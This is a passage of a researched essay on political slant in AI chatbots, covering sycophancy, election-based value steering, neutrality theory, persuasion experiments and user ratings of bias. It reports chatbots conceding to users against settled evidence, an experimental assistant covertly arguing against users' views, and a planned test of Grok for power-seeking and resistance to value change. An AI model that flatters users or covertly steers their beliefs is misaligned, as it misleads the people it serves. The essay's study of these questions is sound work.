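Nogueira and colleagues describe sycophancy as two to three times higher in debate, but the medians are about 1.6 times higher. The difference may also partly reflect how they judged the answers. In debates, a language model judged whether the chatbot conceded, pushed back or stayed balanced, so admitting that an argument was strong could count as agreement. But some models also conceded to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change, where the evidence favors one side.

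The low scores for Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that developers can train models to hold a position under pressure. But a model that resists arguments may still rely on stereotypes. Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2, was among the models most responsive to identity labels in Fu's study.

### Mirroring one person and reflecting the public

Many chatbots now store information about their users, so a user may reveal a political identity without mentioning it in the current conversation. According to Penn State, researchers there and at MIT studied this with 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. MIT News reports that earlier conversation made the models mirror users' political views more, but only when it contained information about those views. Participants said the models' inferences about their political beliefs were right only about half the time.

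Chatbots also don't fully mirror their users. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya summarises a *Financial Times* analysis that compared the most widely used chatbots with tens of thousands of real survey responses. Every major chatbot nudged users towards more moderate views, Grok towards the centre-right and the others towards the centre-left, which a chatbot that only repeated its users' opinions wouldn't do.

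Still, chatbots already mirror individual users considerably, which is very different from reflecting an average. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, Americans were split almost evenly over whether immigration should rise, fall or stay the same. A chatbot that reflected the public would tell every user about this split. One that mirrored individuals perfectly would instead tell each of the three groups that it was right. Its combined answers would match the poll, but no user would learn from them how divided the country was.

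If a chatbot has information about a user's politics, its agreement may only reflect the user's own views. This is a problem for the average-user argument, which treats the answer as evidence of what other people think. A screenshot of such an answer is even harder to interpret, because it rarely shows what information the chatbot had about the user.

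## The proposal to set a chatbot's politics by election results

A developer who wants a chatbot to reflect the public, rather than each user, has to decide whose views count and how to measure them. In February 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, told *Wired* that election results would be a good default for steering models' views. He thought a model should lean slightly towards Donald Trump because Trump had won the popular vote, though he didn't want it to agree with Trump about everything.

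The method behind the suggestion comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. The researchers measured what models prefer and then retrained one of them to share the preferences of a simulated group of Americans. Their experiment didn't use election results, but it tested the more basic question of whether a developer can move a model's political preferences towards those of a chosen public.

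### From paired choices to a ranking

The researchers asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or the introduction of a national carbon tax. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, so that a habit of picking A would cancel out.

They then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because models don't always repeat the same choice, each outcome gets a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ², instead of one fixed number. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then:

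P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. If the carbon tax has an average of 0.5, the kayak has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the tax about 69% of the time. The fitting program adjusts the averages and variances until such predictions match the model's actual choices as closely as possible.

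The fitted numbers correctly predicted 92% of the GPT-4o choices that the program had not seen, compared with about 50% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent values. Most models had similar preferences on 150 US policy proposals, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left lean.

Forcing a choice may create some of these preferences. In the paper, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar ranking when GPT-4o had to favour one side, but the model valued the lives equally when it could pick a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly about its preferences, even the model that chose these options least often did so 48% of the time.

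A model's preferences also vary with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make paired choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences held, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. So a model retrained on bare A-or-B questions may not show the same politics when a user asks it for an essay.

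A consistent ranking also doesn't mean that a model works towards what it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found consistent rankings, including of policies, in seven newer models. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51% of the time. This weakens the claim that models have goals, but it matters less for the election proposal, which is about the opinions in a chatbot's answers.

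### The simulated citizens' assembly

In a real citizens' assembly, organisers choose residents by lot, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Mazeika and colleagues imitated the selection and the vote. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, ethnicity, occupation, income and home state, and randomly made each one a Democrat or a Republican, with equal odds. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then answered as each of the six people.

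The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the assembly did. If four of the six citizens preferred A, the target was to choose A 67% of the time. To protect the model's other abilities, the training also penalised changes in how it processed ordinary text. After training it on 10,196 questions, the researchers tested it on 2,550 new ones. It agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training. Its policy preferences also moved away from those of other models, a shift the researchers describe as a visible reduction in political bias.

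This training has one clear advantage, which is that the model does best by reproducing a split in opinion, whereas feedback training can turn a 60–40 split among raters into near-unanimity. But the 90.6% figure is only how often the model picked the majority's side, so it doesn't show whether the model reproduced the proportions.

The figure also measures agreement with Llama's simulation of Americans, and language models simulate populations poorly. GPT-4 exaggerated the average American's views in the study by Motoki and colleagues, and newer models often give invented citizens nearly identical opinions. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) brought models' answers closer to real political views by training the models to reason before answering, but some bias remained.

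The high score is itself a sign of this problem. If the simulated public is split 60–40 on a question, six citizens drawn at random will produce the correct majority 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and the wrong majority 18% of the time. No model could have predicted 90% of the verdicts if such splits had been common, so the simulated citizens probably agreed on most questions. Such agreement is natural when choosing between receiving $10 and $500,000, but it would be surprising on contested policies.

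The set-up divides the simulated citizens evenly between the parties. This is close to the 2024 presidential vote, which Trump won by 49.8% to 48.3%, but the split would have been the same after a landslide. The instructions also treated the parties differently, telling the model not to assume "far left ideologies" for Democrats or "moderate ideologies" for Republicans. The researchers may have wanted to offset the model's own left lean, but the wording probably moved the target to the right independently of any vote.

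Mazeika and colleagues justify using an assembly partly on the grounds that deliberation can produce a balanced consensus, but their simulated citizens never talked to one another, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, they call the retraining a proof of concept. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* says that deciding whose values to encode "remains a critical open problem".

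There is little sign that Grok follows the proposal, though Hendrycks's role at xAI might have made it the likely first product to do so. In a draft risk framework, xAI (2025) planned to test Grok's utility function for power-seeking and for resistance to having its values changed, with no mention of politics. The August 2025 version still cites *Utility Engineering* but no longer lists those tests. Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly recommended Republicans in the 2026 midterms, so it was clearly not following a nearly even national vote.

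### The case for following the electorate

The political opinions a chatbot gives now come from web text, hired raters and company instructions, none of which the public chose. Election results would be a source that the developer doesn't control. Citizens who have never used a chatbot can vote, and people who write more don't get extra votes, though they do have more influence on training text.

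A public standard would also restrain the owner. If xAI had promised to follow the electorate, Musk would have needed evidence of a change in public opinion before altering Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Outsiders could compare the chatbot's answers with survey data, as Santurkar and colleagues did, to check whether the company had kept its promise. A promise to be "truth-seeking" is much harder to check on questions of value.

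If a chatbot can't be neutral, following the electorate may be the fairest way to choose its slant, especially compared with following one person's preferences. But an election result contains much less information than the proposal needs, because a vote for a candidate is a single choice between two large packages of policies. In November 2024, about 52% of Arizona's voters chose Trump, while about 62% voted to put a right to abortion in the state constitution. A chatbot that inferred Arizonans' views on abortion from the presidential vote would get the majority's view wrong.

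It is also unclear what a slight lean towards the winner would mean. The chatbot could take Trump's side on 51 issues out of 100, or give his position slightly more space on every issue. The developer would have to choose between these and decide which result counts. Hillary Clinton won more votes than Trump in 2016 but lost the presidency. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the votes.

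Opinion polls solve part of this problem because they measure opinion on each issue separately. But they also give the developer back some discretion, since someone must choose the questions, and the wording can change the answers. A developer could limit that discretion by committing in advance to an independent pollster's questions.

### Users, voters and the person asking

A chatbot could mirror its users rather than the electorate, and the average-user argument literally refers to users. The two groups differ considerably. About half of American adults don't use AI chatbots at all, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. The table uses figures for ChatGPT from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*. The last two columns are estimates based on the approximate size of each age group.

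| Age | Share who use ChatGPT | Share of US adults | Share of ChatGPT's US adult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 20% | 28% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 33% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 24% | 20% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 23% | 10% |

People aged 65 and over make up nearly a quarter of American adults but only about a tenth of ChatGPT's adult users. AI use also varies with income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises a June 2025 Census Bureau survey on whether anyone in a household had recently used AI. The share answering yes was 40% in households earning under $25,000 and 77% in those earning at least $150,000. It was 30% among respondents who had not finished high school and 56% among those with some college education.

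These differences would affect the answers. In Gallup's 2026 poll, younger adults and college graduates were the most likely to favour more immigration. If chatbot users hold views typical of their age and education, a chatbot that mirrored them would favour immigration more than one that mirrored all adults.

The user base also changes quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. An average over conversations would give these frequent users far more weight than occasional users. An average over political conversations would be different again, because few people have them. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults used chatbots to get this information.

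Matching a chatbot's politics to election results avoids giving frequent users more influence, but it leaves out people who don't vote. Roughly a third of eligible Americans did not vote in 2024, and teenagers, non-citizens and users in other countries could not vote.

A chatbot could instead reflect each user's own politics, which Hendrycks told *Wired* might happen in future. This would not require an average, and nobody would have to accept the majority's politics. But the chatbot would be designed to agree with its users, as sycophantic models already do unintentionally.

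### What a majority can decide

The third premise of the average-user argument is that a chatbot should say what the average user thinks. A chatbot that did this on factual questions would spread common mistakes. In October 2023, for example, 77% of Americans told Gallup that there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, but FBI figures show that violent crime fell by about 3% that year.

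Hendrycks's suggestion is most plausible if supporters restrict mirroring to questions of value. That restriction is hard to apply because many political questions mix values with facts. Whether a city needs more police, for example, depends partly on whether crime is rising. Someone has to separate the factual part from the rest, and a developer with a political slant could do so in a biased way.

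A chatbot that follows the majority on questions of value can leave out other views. On immigration, where Gallup's 2026 poll found no majority, a chatbot that recommended the most popular option would give every user the view of about a third of the population. Elections give the losing side another chance, but a small religious or ethnic minority could lose every time on the questions that matter most to it.

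The answers could also change abruptly. Joe Biden won the popular vote by about 4.5 points in 2020, and Trump won it by about 1.5 points in 2024. If the chatbot took the winner's side, this modest shift would have reversed its position on every issue that divides the parties. A chatbot that leaned in proportion to the vote would change less, but its answers could still go out of date between elections. A majority wanted less immigration in 2024 but no longer did by June 2026, more than two years before the next presidential election.

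The proposal could also become circular. If a chatbot favours the winner of the last election and persuades some of its users, it gives that side an advantage in the next one. With only 8% of adults asking chatbots about the 2026 elections, the effect may be small for now. It would grow with use, and election results would depend more on the chatbots whose politics they were meant to set.

### When majorities contradict each other

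Even with perfect polling and sensible voters, mirroring can produce contradictory answers. Suppose the public consists of three groups of equal size, and each accepts two of the following claims:

| Group | Taxes should not rise | Spending should not fall | The deficit should shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | Two thirds | Two thirds | Two thirds |

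The deficit is the gap between what a government spends and what it collects. If economic growth can't raise more revenue, the only ways to shrink the deficit are to raise taxes or cut spending. Each group accepts this and has a consistent position. The first tolerates the deficit, the second would cut spending and the third would raise taxes. But a chatbot that followed the majority on each question would endorse all three claims, even though no budget could satisfy them all and no group holds all three.

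The developer could let the chatbot settle two of the questions by majority and work out the third. If it settles taxes and spending first, the deficit can't shrink. If it settles taxes and the deficit first, spending has to fall, and if it settles spending and the deficit first, taxes have to rise. Each conclusion has only one group's support. By choosing the order, the developer would choose the policy, a power that mirroring was supposed to remove.

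Better polling can't remove the problem. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining people's views on connected claims like these can guarantee a consistent result while meeting three conditions: it must accept whatever consistent views each person holds, count everyone equally, and decide every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim.

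The simulated assembly could run into a similar problem. Suppose one citizen ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent these majorities, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

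Copying a single party's programme would avoid the contradiction if the programme were consistent, which is an advantage of elections over separate polls on each issue. But the chatbot would have to defend the whole programme, including the parts that most voters reject.

### Sampling opinions or asking for rules

One reply is to stop looking for a single answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when the user asks for it, or give each answer as often as people in a population give it.

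The last of these is a form of mirroring that still represents minority views. If 29% of the public wants less immigration, the chatbot would favor less immigration in 29% of its answers. This can also avoid the budget contradiction if the chatbot adopts one group's whole position throughout a conversation. If it sampled each answer separately, it would still endorse all three claims in 8 out of 27 conversations, or about 30%. However, each user would get a randomly chosen political recommendation, and most would not know that another user had received the opposite one.

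Presenting the range of answers is better for a person trying to make up their mind. It means dropping the idea that the chatbot should say what the average user thinks, and somebody must still decide which answers are reasonable enough to include.

Another option is to ask the public how a chatbot should behave, rather than what it should believe. People who disagree about immigration may still agree that a chatbot should explain both sides. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic kept the rules that had support across groups that otherwise tended to vote differently, then trained a small model to follow them.

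About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, though the public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. In Anthropic's tests, the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, but the two had similar political leanings on the Pew questions from Santurkar's study. Public rules can therefore make the process more democratic without bringing the chatbot's opinions closer to the public's.

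For its collective alignment project, published in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided which objections to accept and revised parts of the document accordingly.

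Both projects asked people for rules but gave them no way to enforce those rules. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting limits in advance and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For chatbots, this could mean that a panel of citizens, rather than the developer, judges whether the answers follow the public's rules.

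## The argument that neutrality is impossible but can be approximated

A developer who doesn't want to copy the opinions of voters or users can try to keep the chatbot from taking sides. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that full neutrality is impossible for any chatbot and not always desirable, but that developers can get closer to it in eight ways.

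### Why full neutrality may be out of reach

Some of their reasons are philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Moderates have a political position too, so moving to the centre doesn't avoid taking one. Staying out of a dispute can help whichever side is already stronger. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a chatbot was neutral, because they can't predict all the effects of its answers or see its developer's intentions.

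Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, illustrates the problem with the centre by imagining two citizens who want different amounts of the same thing, -4 and 6. A government that supplies 1 is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants 1, supplying that amount favours them, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Similarly, keeping immigration at its present level is a compromise between more and less, but it is also what about a third of Americans want. Iwasa adds that the government could make the three distances nearly equal by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. A chatbot that refuses every political question is neutral in much the same way.

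Other reasons are technical. Training text and raters can both introduce slant. A model that is neutral on average can also lean in a particular answer, because it chooses its words partly at random. Fisher and colleagues add that neutrality has drawbacks. Users may want an opinion, and an answer that covers every view may overwhelm them. If one side's sources are less reliable, balance may also mean including worse information.

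Not all of these arguments show that neutrality is impossible. Slanted data and random word choice prevent perfect neutrality, but they also prevent perfect accuracy, which developers still pursue. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political philosopher Patten accepts that the values behind neutrality are not themselves neutral, but denies that this is a problem. A country that stays out of a dispute between two neighbours to please a third still acts neutrally towards the two. Patten argues that the state should be neutral because people deserve a fair chance to pursue the lives they have chosen, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh this one. A developer could similarly justify neutrality by appealing to users' right to make up their own minds, and accept exceptions.

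### Equal treatment, equal effect and silence

"Neutral" can mean giving each side the same help (equal treatment), leaving neither side better off relative to the other (equal effect), or saying nothing about the disputed matter (silence). Philosophers developed these standards mainly for governments dealing with rival ways of life, but they also apply to chatbots.

Patten distinguishes equal treatment from equal effect using the example of a public field that a town opens to every team sport. Softball and cricket players have the same right to book it, but if only a handful of people want to play cricket, they won't have enough players for a game, and only the softball players benefit. Silence can have unequal effects too. Iwasa repeats an example in which two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. The philosopher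 Joseph Raz concluded from this case that acting neutrally can be unfair.

Some philosophers judge neutrality by intentions instead. Patten objects that a government could then set up an official church to strengthen its own authority, without judging that religion to be true, and still count as neutral. By the same test, a left lean that OpenAI never intended would count as neutral, so intentions don't help much in judging a chatbot's answers.

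Suppose a user asks whether the government should introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. A chatbot that uses equal treatment sets out the cases for and against with the same depth and care. A chatbot that uses silence explains the policy but gives no arguments, so the user has only the ones they have already heard.

If neutrality means having an equal effect on both sides, a chatbot may have to present one case less persuasively than the other. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly against people's views on a basic income. One conversation moved supporters against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers varied), but moved opponents towards it by only 0.22. If a balanced answer worked the same way,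 presenting both cases equally well would shift opinion against a basic income overall. To keep the effects equal, the chatbot would have to weaken the case against the policy or strengthen the case for it.

Equal treatment is the most practical of these standards, because a developer can control what the chatbot writes and readers can check it. Equal effect would require experiments on every question, and a chatbot that met it would sometimes hold back good arguments. But giving a chatbot equal instructions for both sides doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In another part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to bring up a basic income where it fitted the conversation, arguing for it with some users and against it with others. The subject came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per user when the chatbot argued for the policy and 1.8 when it argued against it. When arguing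 against the policy, the chatbot also often began by acknowledging the benefits.

### Whether neutrality comes in degrees

Fisher and colleagues base their idea of approximation on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz gives them less support than the remark suggests. Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, describes him as a liberal who thought the state should actively promote people's good, and Iwasa says Raz argued that a state cannot even approximate neutrality.

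The remark and the argument are compatible because the size of a deviation depends on the baseline. Raz thought there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for choosing between them. His example was Uruguay, which had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia while they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful that only one of them lacked. Most people would call starting to supply it during the war a breach of neutrality. But if withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay would also have breached its neutrality by doing nothing.

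The same difficulty arises when a rich campaign and a poor one both ask a chatbot for help with leaflets. Helping both equally probably benefits the poor campaign more, since the rich one could have paid a writer, while refusing both preserves the rich campaign's advantage. Each policy is neutral by one standard and partial by another. A developer can still claim to be closer to equal treatment, which outsiders can measure, but has to defend choosing that standard.

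### Eight techniques and their costs

The table applies each of the eight techniques to the question about a basic income. The example answers are invented, and most of the drawbacks are ones Fisher and colleagues identify.

| Technique | Applies to | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | "I can't help with political questions." | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as their legal rights |
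| Avoidance | One answer | "A basic income is a regular payment to everyone." | Leaves the question unanswered, and the chosen fact can hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | One answer | "Supporters expect it to reduce poverty. Critics expect it to cost too much and discourage work." | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | One answer | "I would support it, but that is a left-leaning view." | The answer can still influence people |
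| Uniform neutrality | One chatbot | The same answer for users in Texas and California | Ignores users' individual needs, and the shared answer can be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | One chatbot | "You favour small government, so you should probably oppose it." | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | One chatbot | A public notice that the chatbot tends to favour welfare spending | The slant remains |
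| Neutrality through diversity | All chatbots | One company's chatbot argues for it and another's argues against it | Contradictory answers can confuse users, and some chatbots may spread misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. None meets all five, and uniform neutrality comes closest with four. They define fairness as the impartial treatment of all viewpoints and use it to judge how close a chatbot is to true neutrality. But by their own ratings, output transparency, system transparency and reflective neutrality fail this criterion. The two kinds of transparency are better described as ways to manage a slant than to reduce it, and reflective neutrality just mirrors the individual user.

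The high rating for uniform neutrality also seems generous. Uniform neutrality includes treating comparable politicians such as Donald Trump and Barack Obama alike, which is a real constraint. But giving every user the same answer does not prevent slant if that answer favours one side.

Most people who ask for a neutral answer probably mean reasonable pluralism, and several models already practised it in early 2025. When Fisher and colleagues asked about 150 political topics, GPT-4o presented more than one view 99% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 69% of the time and took a side without saying so in 21% of its answers. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and the labels recorded only whether several views were present, so an answer could give one side most of the space and still count as pluralist.

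The same test included questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the researchers wanted direct answers to these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of them. That figure is rough, since human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on these questions only about half the time, but it suggests that a model that tends to give balanced answers can also do so on questions where few people want balance.

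### When experts agree and parties do not

Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree for when a chatbot should give a balanced answer. If a user wants an opinion on a widely debated topic, such as gun control, the chatbot should present the main views. If there is little debate, as with slavery, it should answer directly. If a user wants information about contested facts, it should present several interpretations, or refuse if the user seems to be asking in bad faith.

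The tree's weakness is that people can dispute a fact long after the evidence has settled it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that whether human activity causes climate change is a difficult question for their tree. If political disagreement is enough to make a fact "contested", a party could get equal space for a false claim by repeating it.

Google's Gemini gave an extreme example of false balance in February 2024, when a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society and it replied that individuals should decide for themselves. Andrew Hall, who recounts this in a Free Systems essay, proposes that a chatbot should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, but explain the main perspectives and be open about uncertainty when the evidence is mixed or the answer depends on competing values.

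Users can't be relied on to correct false balance themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether the listener felt the persuader had made things up. A reader who sees a sound claim beside an unsound one may therefore give them similar weight.

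Critics of fact-based answers reply that a statement presented as fact can contain a value judgement. For example, nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity, but calling it "safe" also requires a judgement about how much risk people should accept. The choice of measure can also decide a political argument, as it did when Grok switched between counting deaths and counting incidents of political violence.

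The best response to both charges is to separate questions of fact from questions of value. A chatbot should state plainly that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and explain how scientists know. It can mention that some politicians disagree without presenting their view as equally well supported. But people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether to tax carbon, because they differ on how much to pay now to protect future generations, so the chatbot should present the cases for and against a tax. When reasonable measures give different results, as with political violence, it should report the results for each.

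This rule is fair only if the developer applies it to facts that are awkward for each side. A chatbot that was blunt about climate change but vague about nuclear power's safety record would be slanted even if every sentence were true. Following the rule also means accepting unequal effects on the two sides, since a true statement usually helps the side it supports.

Somebody still has to decide when experts agree. Hall doesn't want a single group of experts to decide this for every chatbot, so he asks companies to document when their models default to neutrality and when they state a conclusion. Outsiders could then challenge these decisions, though the decisions still would not be neutral.

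### How far slanted chatbots move people

Slant matters more if it changes what people think or do. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine being a mayor and divide spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant discussed an initial plan with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had set up to be liberal, conservative or neutral, then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

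The participants also discussed little-known political topics with the chatbot. On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved members of both parties to the left, so an answer with no deliberate slant can still move people towards one side. About 54% of the people who talked to a slanted version recognised the slant, but it seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't. This comparison is weak because the sample was small and people who notice slant may be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons.

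Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and human persuaders argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, a model increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, with both measured against an unrelated conversation. Much of the AI's effect on political views faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

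The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. It disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A chatbot might therefore slant an answer just by giving one side more claims, even if all of them were true. Checks for equal treatment should count claims as well as judge tone.

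In both of those studies, people had agreed to discuss whatever subject the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 people to use a specially built assistant, and after four weeks randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view on a basic income, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

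The researchers then asked about a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument had shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert assistant mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw a mention. Even those who saw its arguments moved much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained case. Users of the covert assistant also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

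These results suggest that political slant matters most when a user asks about politics directly. A slanted answer is then the main subject of the conversation, though most chatbots don't try to persuade. Few conversations are political. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But their experiment covered a single issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot, so it can't show what a slant across many subjects would do over several years.

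### The case for a market of partisan chatbots

If every chatbot has some slant, users might be better off with many openly partisan ones than with one that claims to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues trace this idea, called neutrality through diversity, to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 argument that good ideas win through open competition. No company would have to define neutrality for everyone, and users could compare several answers. The covert experiment offers some support, since users were less willing to stay with a biased assistant.

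Newspapers offer a precedent. In 1870 nearly 90% of American urban dailies that covered politics advertised a party affiliation, according to research that Free Systems cites. From 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because frequencies were scarce. Critics say many stations avoided controversy instead. Scarcity is a poor reason to impose a similar rule on chatbots, since RightWingGPT showed that one person can make a partisan chatbot for little money.

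The main problem with this proposal is that it relies on people consulting more than one chatbot. Someone who picks the chatbot that agrees with them will mostly hear their own side. The users who became less willing to keep the covert assistant had one that argued against their views, so the experiment doesn't show that people would leave a chatbot that flattered them. Competition doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Arya's reported instructions to doubt the Holocaust would add to the variety of answers but leave its users worse informed.

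Openness about a chatbot's slant may offer users only limited protection against it. In the mayor experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised the slant still moved towards it. But perceived political bias makes language models less persuasive, according to the title of a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison that Velez and colleagues cite.

A better argument for diversity is that competing suppliers with different politics would limit any one company's power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the most persuasive model, its supplier could still decide which positions it would argue for. This is a good reason to allow partisan chatbots, but not to give up on balanced ones. A single chatbot can offer much of the same variety if it presents both sides by default and argues for either one equally well on request.

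Users who choose between chatbots need to know how each one leans politically. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" showing a system's position on several political scales and describing its training data and the people who rated its answers. Each country would need its own version because political divisions differ between countries. The researchers warn that a government choosing the scales could abuse that power by requiring a score for how much the model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and usually can't force companies to take part.

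## Users' ratings of slant and the tests of 2026

Labeling a chatbot's political lean requires someone to measure it. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked ordinary people to do this. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the short prose answers to 10,007 Americans, who judged whether they seemed slanted. Each person made 18 assessments, for a total of 180,126. Many earlier tests instead made models pick options from a questionnaire, which creates problems.

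### How the ratings worked

The questions covered subjects such as transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), raters compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them, so their feelings about Musk or OpenAI could not easily affect the result. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says that raters chose which answer was more biased, or said that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers could then calculate how often raters saw a model's answers as biased and which side they thought it favoured. A model's score is the average of its ratings.

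An average can hide disagreement. If half the raters think an answer leans left and the other half think it leans equally far right, its average score is neutral. Separate scores for Democrats and Republicans help reveal such cases.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. They saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which had the weakest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were not statistically distinguishable from neutral. Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also thought most companies' models leaned left.

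The researchers repeated the survey in late summer 2025, shortly after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. This time, according to Free Systems, respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and Gemini was the only one they did not place noticeably to the left. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown by party. The survey may have used a different version of Grok from the one on X, which could explain its score. xAI's political instructions applied to the public chatbot, and reporters had found the version without them much more neutral.

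Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "complex", "sides" and "balance" more often, and raters, especially Republicans, saw less left-wing slant in them. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. Raters also thought the neutral answers were better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

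### Does perceived slant count as bias?

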